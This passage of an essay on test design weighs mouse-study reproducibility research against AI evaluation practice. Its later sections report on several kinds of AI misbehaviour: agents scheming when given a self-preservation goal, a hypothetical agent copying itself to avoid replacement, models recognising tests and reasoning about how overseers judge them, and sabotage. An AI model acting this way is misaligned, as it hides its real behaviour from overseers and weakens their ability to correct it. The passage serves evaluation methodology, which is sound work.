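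Variation made small experiments more likely to miss the effect. With 12 animals in total, the share of experiments that missed it rose from 30 percent in one laboratory to 36 percent in three. Voelkl and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that several laboratories are better when a single-laboratory experiment would have at least 80 percent power.

These simulations tested variation under close to ideal conditions. The 50 studies differed in animals and procedures as well as location, probably by more than laboratories following one protocol would. The simulated experiments also drew on the same studies that defined the true effect. The measured gain therefore comes from varying everything that differs between studies, which few researchers can do.

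### Spreading tests over time

Varying the time of testing is much cheaper. Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, tested the same two strains in one laboratory in the early morning, the late morning and the afternoon. On several measures, DBA/2 mice were more anxious and explored less than C57BL/6 mice in one or both of the morning sessions, but the difference disappeared in the afternoon. A laboratory that tested only in the afternoon would have concluded that the strains did not differ on those measures.

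Bodden and colleagues then regrouped the data into six imaginary experiments. Three were standardised, each using mice from a single time of day, and three were varied, each mixing mice from two times. The differences between strains were significantly more consistent among the varied experiments than among the standardised ones (p = 0.001).

Much of this result follows from how Bodden and colleagues built the comparison. The standardised experiments differed mainly in time of day, so mixing times was bound to make their results more alike. With only three times available, any two mixed experiments also had at least one time in common. If each took half its mice from each of two times, the variance between experiments due to time would fall to a quarter, whereas it would only halve if the experiments shared no times. The study shows that time of day can change the result of a comparison,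 but it can't show that mixing times makes different laboratories agree, which they leave open.

von Kortzfleisch, Karp and colleagues (2020), in *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population*, ran real replicates over a year and a half, again in one laboratory. They carried out four conventional experiments, each with nine mice per strain tested together. Another four experiments also used nine mice per strain but tested them in three batches, a few weeks apart. Staff, temperature and noise could change between batches as they would between separate studies.

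The four strains gave six pairwise comparisons. Batching made results more consistent in three of them, and both designs were fairly consistent in the other three. Among 96 results, four differed significantly between the conventional experiments and none between the batched ones. Four in 96 is about what chance would produce at the 5 percent level, so the laboratory may have had little inconsistency to remove.

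### Experimenters and breeding sites

Two later studies varied factors that looked stronger, but neither improved reproducibility. *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues, 2022) compared the same two mouse strains on ten measures in three laboratories. In each laboratory, one person tested 12 mice per strain for the standardised design, while three people tested four mice per strain each, at different times, for the varied design. The team expected the varied design to produce better agreement between laboratories because earlier research had identified the experimenter as one of the strongest influences on how mice behave.

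The varied design did not significantly improve either the consistency of the strain difference or the accuracy of its estimated size. In both designs, C57BL/6 mice reared up less often than DBA/2 mice in one laboratory and more often in another. The team repeated the analysis with ten other assignments of experimenters to designs, and only one favoured the varied design on consistency.

The breakdown of the variance suggests why. For the median measure, the laboratory accounted for 25 percent of the variation and the experimenter for only 5 percent. Another 47 percent came from differences between individual mice that no recorded factor explained. In a commentary, *Systematic heterogenisation to improve reproducibility in animal studies*, Suman and Lino de Oliveira (2022) find the experimenter's share surprisingly low and think it should be re-examined.

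Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023), in *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, varied where the mice came from. Six laboratories each received 24 mice from one breeding site, which was different for each laboratory, and 30 mice from the other five sites. One experimenter ran all the tests with the same equipment. The 14 measures covered body weight, behaviour in a maze and blood chemistry.

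Mixing the sites had almost no effect. Differences between laboratories accounted for 15.3 percent of the variance under both designs. The mixed groups weren't noticeably more diverse than the single-site groups. Their variance was larger in 45 comparisons and smaller in 39. One likely reason is that the six sites belonged to only three companies, which probably raise their mice in similar ways.

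Unlike the others, this study used only one strain and no treatment. It tested whether laboratories obtain the same average measurements, which is like measuring one model's score rather than comparing two models. A factor could leave one strain's averages unchanged and still alter the difference between two strains.

### When variation improved agreement

Most of these results fit a simple account. Suppose a treatment's effect differs between laboratories partly because of a factor that researchers can vary, which contributes a variance of φ². Everything else that differs between the laboratories contributes λ². If each laboratory uses a single level of the factor, the effects vary between laboratories with variance λ² + φ², apart from chance error. If each laboratory averages over k levels, the variance is

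λ² + φ²/k

Varying the factor can therefore remove at most φ². The variance shares from the experimenter study give a rough estimate of the effect, although they include influences that affect both strains equally. With λ² at 25 and φ² at 5, using three experimenters reduces the variance from 30 to 26.7, so the typical disagreement between laboratories shrinks by only about 6 percent. A study with three laboratories and ten measures could not reliably detect such a small change. If the two shares were swapped, the disagreement would shrink by a third.

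So variation helps when the varied factor changes the treatment effect about as much as the real differences between laboratories do. The factor must also be one that actually differs between the experiments whose results are supposed to agree:

| What researchers varied | Its role in the differences between standardised experiments | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole laboratories (simulated) | Accounted for all of them | Large gain |
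| Time of day, one laboratory (regrouped data) | Accounted for most of them | Clear gain |
| Batches over weeks, one laboratory | Probably accounted for most of them | Gain in three of six comparisons |
| Age and cage contents, six laboratories | None, as they were the same everywhere | Weak gain at most |
| Experimenters, three laboratories | Small compared with the laboratory | None found |
| Breeding sites, six laboratories | Small compared with the laboratory | None found |

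The fourth row shows why the 2011 study may have understated the benefit of variation. In the standardised half, all six laboratories used mice of the same age and the same nesting material, so those two factors could not have caused their disagreements. Averaging over two ages does not reduce disagreements caused by lighting or handling, unless the effects of lighting or handling depend on age. If the laboratories had planned their experiments separately, they might well have chosen different ages, and mixing ages would then have had more disagreement to reduce.

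The breeding-site study fits this account less well. The site alone accounted for 4.0 percent of the variance and the laboratory for 11.2 percent, but the combination of site and laboratory accounted for another 11.4 percent. Averaging over five sites should have removed much of that 11.4 percent. Some of it is probably chance, because this kind of estimate rises with the number of combinations, and there were 36. Still, if the account were right, there should have been a small improvement, and the study found none.

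The account was also developed after the results were known. In both later failures, researchers learned that their factor was weak from the same data that showed it hadn't worked. None of these teams measured a factor's influence on a treatment effect, predicted the gain from varying it and then confirmed the prediction in separate laboratories. The clear successes all come from a single laboratory or from resampled data.

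Usui, Macleod and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability*, propose a way to choose in advance which factors to vary. They analysed 1,318 groups of untreated rats from 778 stroke studies and ranked the experimental methods by how much brain damage varied. The standard deviation was 17.9 percent of the average when researchers blocked an artery with a filament, and 52.5 percent when the blockage arose spontaneously. They recommend methods that produce more variation because, they argue, a more diverse group of animals represents the population better.

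However, the meta-analysis did not test whether studies with such methods replicate more often. The relevant quantity for that purpose is how much the treatment effect changes when the method changes, not how much untreated animals vary. A method could make every rat's injury less predictable without changing how well a treatment works. The experiment would then need more animals, but its result would be no more likely to hold under other conditions.

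How inconsistent a treatment appears depends on how researchers measure the spread of its results. Usui and colleagues measured spread as a share of the average damage. By that measure, cooling had the most variable results of any treatment, with a spread 60 percent higher than in untreated animals. But cooling also roughly halved the average damage, so in absolute terms its spread was about 20 percent smaller than in untreated animals. Similarly, a safer model's failure rates can look more erratic only because their average is lower.

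### Lessons for testing AI models

The formula for disagreement between laboratories also applies to comparisons between models. A tester who rewords every question ten times but always uses the same scaffold averages out the influence of wording but not the influence of the scaffold. Rewording the questions under direct questioning, however often, would not have revealed how much the scaffolds in Gringras's experiment changed the gaps between models. Conditions can also have different names but be nearly the same, like breeding sites that belong to the same company, or the two of Hung's formats that gave almost identical results.

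Small tests of AI models carry the same risk as small animal experiments. Voelkl and colleagues' warning about experiments with 12 animals concerns average effects large enough to detect with a few dozen animals. When failures are rare, even thousands of trials can be too few to compare failure rates reliably.

AI evaluators can control their tests more closely than animal researchers can. They can run two models under exactly the same conditions and start every trial afresh, which is impossible with a mouse that remembers its earlier tests. They can also copy prompts, tools and scoring software exactly, whereas no laboratory can copy another's building or staff. Two evaluators who share all of these may therefore agree closely, apart from randomness in the models' answers. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two animal laboratories, because it may only mean that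 both ran the same narrow test, and the result may not hold for users.

The animal studies provide very little evidence about catching rare failures. They measured averages, such as seconds spent in a maze or the volume of damaged tissue, and tested whether differences between those averages replicated. An extreme reaction in one mouse out of a thousand would hardly have affected their results. If a model fails in 1 percent of conditions, a study of 16 random conditions would include no bad condition 85 percent of the time, and varying the conditions would appear to make no difference. A factor may be worth varying in a search for rare failures even if varying it does not make averages more replicable.

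## Which kinds of variation help and which hurt

Changing the test conditions can affect how often the model fails, how the tester measures failures, or both. The next table sorts six kinds of variation by their effect on each aim of a test.

| What varies | Catching a failure | Estimating the rate in use | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor that triggers failures | Helps most | Misleads unless weighted by how common the trigger is | Saves trials, but the order may differ in use |
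| A factor that differs across deployment | Helps if failures depend on it | Necessary | Necessary for a general claim |
| Wording that hardly affects outcomes | Adds little more than a repeat | Adds little more than a repeat | Harmless if the models share it |
| Anything that also alters the scoring | Can reveal or hide failures | Mixes different quantities | Hurts unless each version is compared separately |
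| Signs that reveal a test | Usually hurts | Biases the rate up or down | Hurts if the models react differently |
| A feature that suppresses failures | Helps if some trials leave it out | Must be as common as in use | Harmless if the models share it |

### Factors that trigger failures

Lee and Kang (*LatentMD*, 2026) isolated a trigger for a formatting failure by changing the instructions around otherwise identical tasks. They asked nine language models to write documents in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a line of three backticks opens or closes a block of code. If a model puts its whole answer inside such a block and marks the code examples within it the same way, the end of the first example closes the outer block too early. Software that extracts the block then gets only part of the answer.

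Structural errors appeared in 95.5 percent of answers when the prompt required an outer block, and in 8.1 percent when the prompt forbade one and the model complied. As a control, the models also wrote JSON, a data format with different opening and closing brackets, and made no structural errors. The mark shared by the outer and inner blocks does not fully explain the failures, because at most 35 percent of answers were correct even when the two blocks used different marks.

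In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. They wrote 400 scenarios and switched several factors on and off. With all the factors off, a judge model flagged scheming in 22 to 32 percent of runs, depending on the agent. Pressure alone, such as a threat to replace the agent if it failed, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal, such as self-preservation, raised the share to between 74 and 81 percent for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

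Ruan and colleagues' choice of scenarios probably exaggerates the effect of the goal, because they kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. The judge may also inflate the scheming rates. Compared with human annotators, it had an accuracy and a precision of 83 percent and missed no scheming. These three figures are consistent only if it flagged every run in that sample, including the 17 percent in which the annotators found no scheming. Some of the scheming found with all factors off may therefore be false alarms.

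Testers need far fewer trials to catch a failure when they include its triggers. Among answers to real user requests, Lee and Kang found structural errors in 17.5 percent of those with an outer block and 0.77 percent of those without one. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error, a tester would need about 16 independent answers with an outer block, or about 388 without one.

### Factors that differ in deployment

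A trigger affects users only as often as it occurs. Lee and Kang's real requests came from public collections of chatbot conversations, in which they found 248 requests for Markdown documents likely to contain code. Sixteen models put 7.2 percent of their answers in an outer block without being asked. Weighting the two error rates by how common each type of answer was gives

0.072 × 17.5% + 0.928 × 0.77% ≈ 1.97%

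In the main benchmark, where a third of the prompts required an outer block, about 56 percent of answers had a structural error. That is the error rate when the trigger is common. The figure of 1.97 percent is closer to what users experience, though only for requests of this kind.

A benchmark can also underestimate how often a trigger occurs. When the benchmark prompts gave no instruction about an outer block, GPT-5.6 added one in 0.6 percent of its answers. On the real requests, it added one in 30 answers (13.7 percent), and 7 of those had errors.

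The test environment can cause more forecast error than the choice of conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They replayed the model's own conversations in the test environment, so any difference from the rates in actual use had to come from the environment. They also replayed conversations from the time of an earlier model, which showed the effect of using older conversations. They estimate that with a perfect environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

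Deployment conditions also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more between weeks with the same model than between successive models, although OpenAI sometimes changed the system prompt during a deployment. A sample from a single week could therefore give a misleading rate.

Outside testers rarely have access to recent conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. WildChat is therefore good enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to show that one model fails 30 percent less often than another.

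### Rewording that leaves outcomes nearly unchanged

Some variation makes prompts look different without changing the results much. Lee and Kang's main benchmark has 2,160 prompts, with 15 tasks for each of 144 combinations of wrapping instruction, document structure and language. They randomly drew one task per combination, 500 times over, and compared the results with the full benchmark. The average rate of one type of failure stayed at 38.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between draws. The ranking of the models also hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.975.

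The additional tasks made the results more precise. With 144 prompts, the 95 percent interval for a single model was about 14 points wide, compared with 3.6 points for the full set. The tasks served as repeats, which the benchmark could not get by rerunning the same prompt at a temperature of zero. But a tester looking for a new kind of failure would have gained more from new combinations than from a sixteenth task.

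Testers can't assume that rewording a prompt won't affect the results. Angell and colleagues found far more harmful answers when they chose the riskiest of 25 rewordings with the same meaning. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, recommends testing such changes with pairs of prompts that differ in only one way, such as a typing error.

When the model's answers are partly random, the tester also needs to know how often the result changes when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the results of two such runs differ 4 percent of the time. If results from the original and a reworded version also differ 4 percent of the time, and both versions fail equally often, the rewording behaves much like a repeat. If they differ 12 percent of the time, the rewording acts as a new condition. This check needs many pairs of runs when failures are rare, because in nearly all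 pairs neither run will fail.

### Changes that also alter the scoring

Some changes alter what the tester counts as a failure. Gringras's switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, for example, also changed the grader.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work might come across this news in an email, between messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. It would have to notice what the email meant and then use its tools to copy itself.

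These two tests measure different things, so if 5 percent of answers are "yes" and 1 percent of agents copy themselves, both figures can be correct. An agent may also fail to copy itself because it lacks the skill, which makes it look safer than its answers suggest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider their evidence preliminary and say it is still an open question whether such answers predict what agents do.

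Testers can isolate the effect of scoring by applying two scoring rules to the same answers. Lee and Kang did this by checking content and structure separately. They found acceptable content in 66.4 percent of the answers, but 57.2 percent of those had broken structure. A grader who checked only content would have missed the broken structure.

The headline measure, the share of answers with good content but broken structure, can mislead when used to compare models. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest rate, 1.4 percent, because only 15.5 percent of its answers had acceptable content. When the prompt required an outer block, its structure was broken in 84.8 percent of cases. Models should therefore be compared using the same scoring rule, with separate results for each rule if the test uses more than one.

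### Settings that reveal the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own runs as real use or a test, monitored its reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its overseers would judge it:

| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
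|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The conventional tests included exam questions, programming tasks and scenarios about deception, yet the model recognised at least 98.9 percent of the runs from each as tests. Varied conditions do not make a test realistic if they all share signs of being artificial. The model often relied on obvious signs, such as a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

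Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of the trials as tests, the measured failure rate is 0.2 percent, and a tester needs about 1,497 trials instead of 149 for a 95 percent chance of catching a failure. Recognition also distorts comparisons between models, since a second model with the same behaviour that recognises only half the trials would have a measured rate of 1 percent and look five times worse.

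Tests can also overstate how much a model would misbehave in reality. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) distinguishes between a model that believes its surroundings are simulated and one that recognises the purpose of the test. The first may misbehave more because nothing seems to be at stake, while the second may behave better. In more than half of their runs, most of the models in that study considered whether internet services were simulated.

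Some evidence suggests that artificial settings can inflate failure rates. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues on Google's Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. Because the drop reflects both changes together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

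Testers need to locate the signs that reveal a test before they can remove them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a way to do this. The researchers ran both ordinary work tasks and test scenarios in two simulated environments, one of which they had improved. If a model mistakes an ordinary task for a test, the signs must be in the environment. If it recognises only the test scenarios as tests, the signs are in the scenarios themselves.

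Simulated tools are a common weak point. Williams and colleagues had a language model generate the results of an agent's tool calls, and a second model tried to pick out the simulated run from a pair with one real run. The second model's error rate was 11.6 percent at first and rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

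Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is a useful but incomplete check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in safety tests and in real use, and treats a high rate in tests as a sign that the scenarios are contrived. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In the OpenAI data, the model mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in only 1.2 percent of the runs on tests for cheating, although it classified all of them as tests when asked.

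### Features that suppress failures

Including more features in every test can make some failures harder to find. *Swarm Testing* (Groce, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a program that stores a stack of items and crashes when the stack holds more than 32. A "push" adds an item and a "pop" removes one. If each test mixes pushes and pops equally, the stack seldom grows that large, and about 1 test in 370,000 crashes the program. If a third of the tests use only pushes, about 1 test in 16 does.

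Here the pops actively prevent the failure. Features can also suppress failures passively by taking up space in a test of limited length. In both cases the remedy is to leave out a random selection of features from each test, which Groce and colleagues call swarm testing. They tried it on 17 versions of C compilers, the programs that turn C code into a form that computers can run. For a week, one machine generated C programs that could use every feature of the language the generator supported. Another generated programs under 1,000 different configurations, each of which left out about half the features:

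| | All features allowed | Random features left out |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 47,477 | 66,699 |
| Programs that crashed a compiler | 22,691 | 15,851 |
| Distinct kinds of crash | 73 | 104 |

Swarm testing found 42 percent more kinds of crash than the usual method, from 30 percent fewer crashing programs. It ran more tests, partly because its programs were simpler and faster to process, but it was still significantly better when Groce and colleagues corrected for this. The total may count some bugs twice because they appear in several versions of the same compiler. When only the buggiest version of each compiler was counted, swarm testing found 56 kinds of crash and the usual method found 37.

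The same feature can trigger one failure and suppress another. Of the crashes that occurred often enough to analyse, 33 percent became more likely when test programs included pointers, which store memory addresses, and 41 percent became less likely. Groce and colleagues had already reported about 400 compiler bugs, yet they predicted poorly which features would matter. They found that varying the features helped less on a simple program with seven features, where one set of 20 random configurations did worse than including every feature.

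Instructions can suppress failures in language models. When the prompt required an outer block, Claude Opus 4.5 made structural errors in 99.6 percent of Lee and Kang's trials. Warnings about the problem reduced this to 21.3 percent on average, and the most explicit warning reduced it to 0.7 percent. A tester who included that warning in every prompt would have about a 50 percent chance of seeing no errors in 100 trials. The same warnings had almost no effect on GLM-4.7, which still failed 97.4 percent of the time.

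In scheming tests, telling an agent that someone was monitoring its actions but not its thoughts raised the rate of scheming by about 5 points in o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the notice may draw the agent's attention to the conflict. Testers should therefore run some trials with each safeguard and some without it, whatever effect they expect. But to estimate the failure rate in use, they have to include the safeguard as often as users will encounter it.

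### Combinations of factors

Some failures occur only when several factors are present at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Four on/off factors give 16 combinations, and ten give 1,024. O'Brien lists dozens of factors for systems that answer questions from documents, from the user's experience to the layout of tables, and concludes that testers have to prioritise.

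A covering design includes every combination of a small number of factors without including every combination of all of them. In a pairwise design, any two factors appear in all four possible combinations. Five conditions are enough for four factors:

| Condition | Long-term goal | Pressure | Monitoring | Web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
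| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The savings increase with the number of factors. Six conditions are enough for ten factors. The tester switches everything off in the first condition, then switches each factor on in a different set of three of the other five. There are ten such sets. Any two sets overlap, so any two factors are on together at least once. Neither set contains the other, so each factor is also on without the other.

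Since a language model may fail only some of the time, each condition needs repeated trials. If the failure occurs in 8.7 percent of trials when the right factors are present, as in the fishing-trip example, 33 trials give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors 33 times each would take 528 trials, compared with 165 for the five conditions in the table.

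A pairwise design can miss a failure that depends on three factors. None of the five conditions combines a long-term goal with neither pressure nor monitoring, so a model that schemes only in that situation would pass. Eight conditions can cover every combination of any three of the four factors, but that only halves the number of conditions in a full test.

How large a test design needs to be therefore depends on how many factors must combine to cause a typical failure. For a file system with 23 features, Groce and colleagues used a design from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers every combination of settings for any five features. It has 167 configurations, compared with about 8.4 million for all combinations. They chose five because they guessed that very few of the bugs would need more. One of their compiler crashes needed only two conditions, that one feature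 was present and another was absent. There is no comparable evidence establishing how many factors language model failures need.

Choosing combinations at random is a simple alternative to a covering design. With 23 features, 120 random configurations are 99 percent likely to cover every combination of three features, and 750 are just as likely to cover every combination of five. In the file-system experiment, random configurations did about as well as the covering design. Covering designs are more useful when each condition takes a lot of work to set up, such as an agent scenario that needs its own files and tools.

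### A design for all three aims

One test can serve all three aims if the tester keeps its parts separate. Suppose the budget is 4,000 trials per model. The tester could divide it as follows:

| Part of the test | Trials per model | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations drawn at random from recent use, one answer each | 3,000 | Number of failures, rate with its interval, and the source and dates of the conversations |
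| 40 suspect conditions, 20 runs each | 800 | Failures in each condition and the factors present, but no overall rate |
| Repeats of failures from the random sample | 200 | Share of repeats that fail again, and failures that turn out to be grading errors |

The random sample is used to estimate the failure rate. If it contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent. Including all 4,000 trials in the sample would lower that limit only to 0.075 percent, so reserving a quarter of them for other uses sacrifices little precision.

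The suspect conditions are meant to catch failures that the random sample is likely to miss. They can include situations in which earlier models failed, known triggers, versions with a safeguard removed, and a small covering design for combinations. Twenty runs of each are enough to expose a failure rate of about 20 percent. The tester can use the split-budget calculation to check whether a suspicion is strong enough to justify the runs. To keep the conditions realistic, the tester can start from real conversations and change only the factor of interest.

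Rerunning a conversation that failed shows whether the failure is a one-off or happens regularly there. A person should also read the answers to check the grader. The repeats should not count toward the overall failure rate, because the tester chose those conversations after seeing them fail. Suppose a random sample has 3 failures in 3,000 trials, a rate of 0.1 percent. If the tester reruns each of the three failed conversations 20 times and half of the repeats fail, including them would give 33 failures in 3,060 trials, or about 1.1 percent.

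Testers should run every model on the same sampled conversations and suspect conditions, with the same tools and scoring. They can then report the paired difference between two models and its standard error, separately for the random sample and the suspect conditions. The results for each suspect condition will also show where the models' ranking reverses. With 3,000 conversations, the chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent is about 73 percent, by the same one-sided calculation as before and without counting any gain from pairing. For rarer failures, the comparison will usually be inconclusive, and the report should give the confidence interval for the difference instead of a ranking.

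The tester should also check both the random sample and the suspect conditions for signs of a test. A separate model can classify each run as real use or a test, and the tester can report the share classified as tests in each part, alongside the share for genuine conversations. If the model under test recognises most of the suspect conditions as tests, finding no failures there is weak evidence that it would behave well in the same situations in real use.
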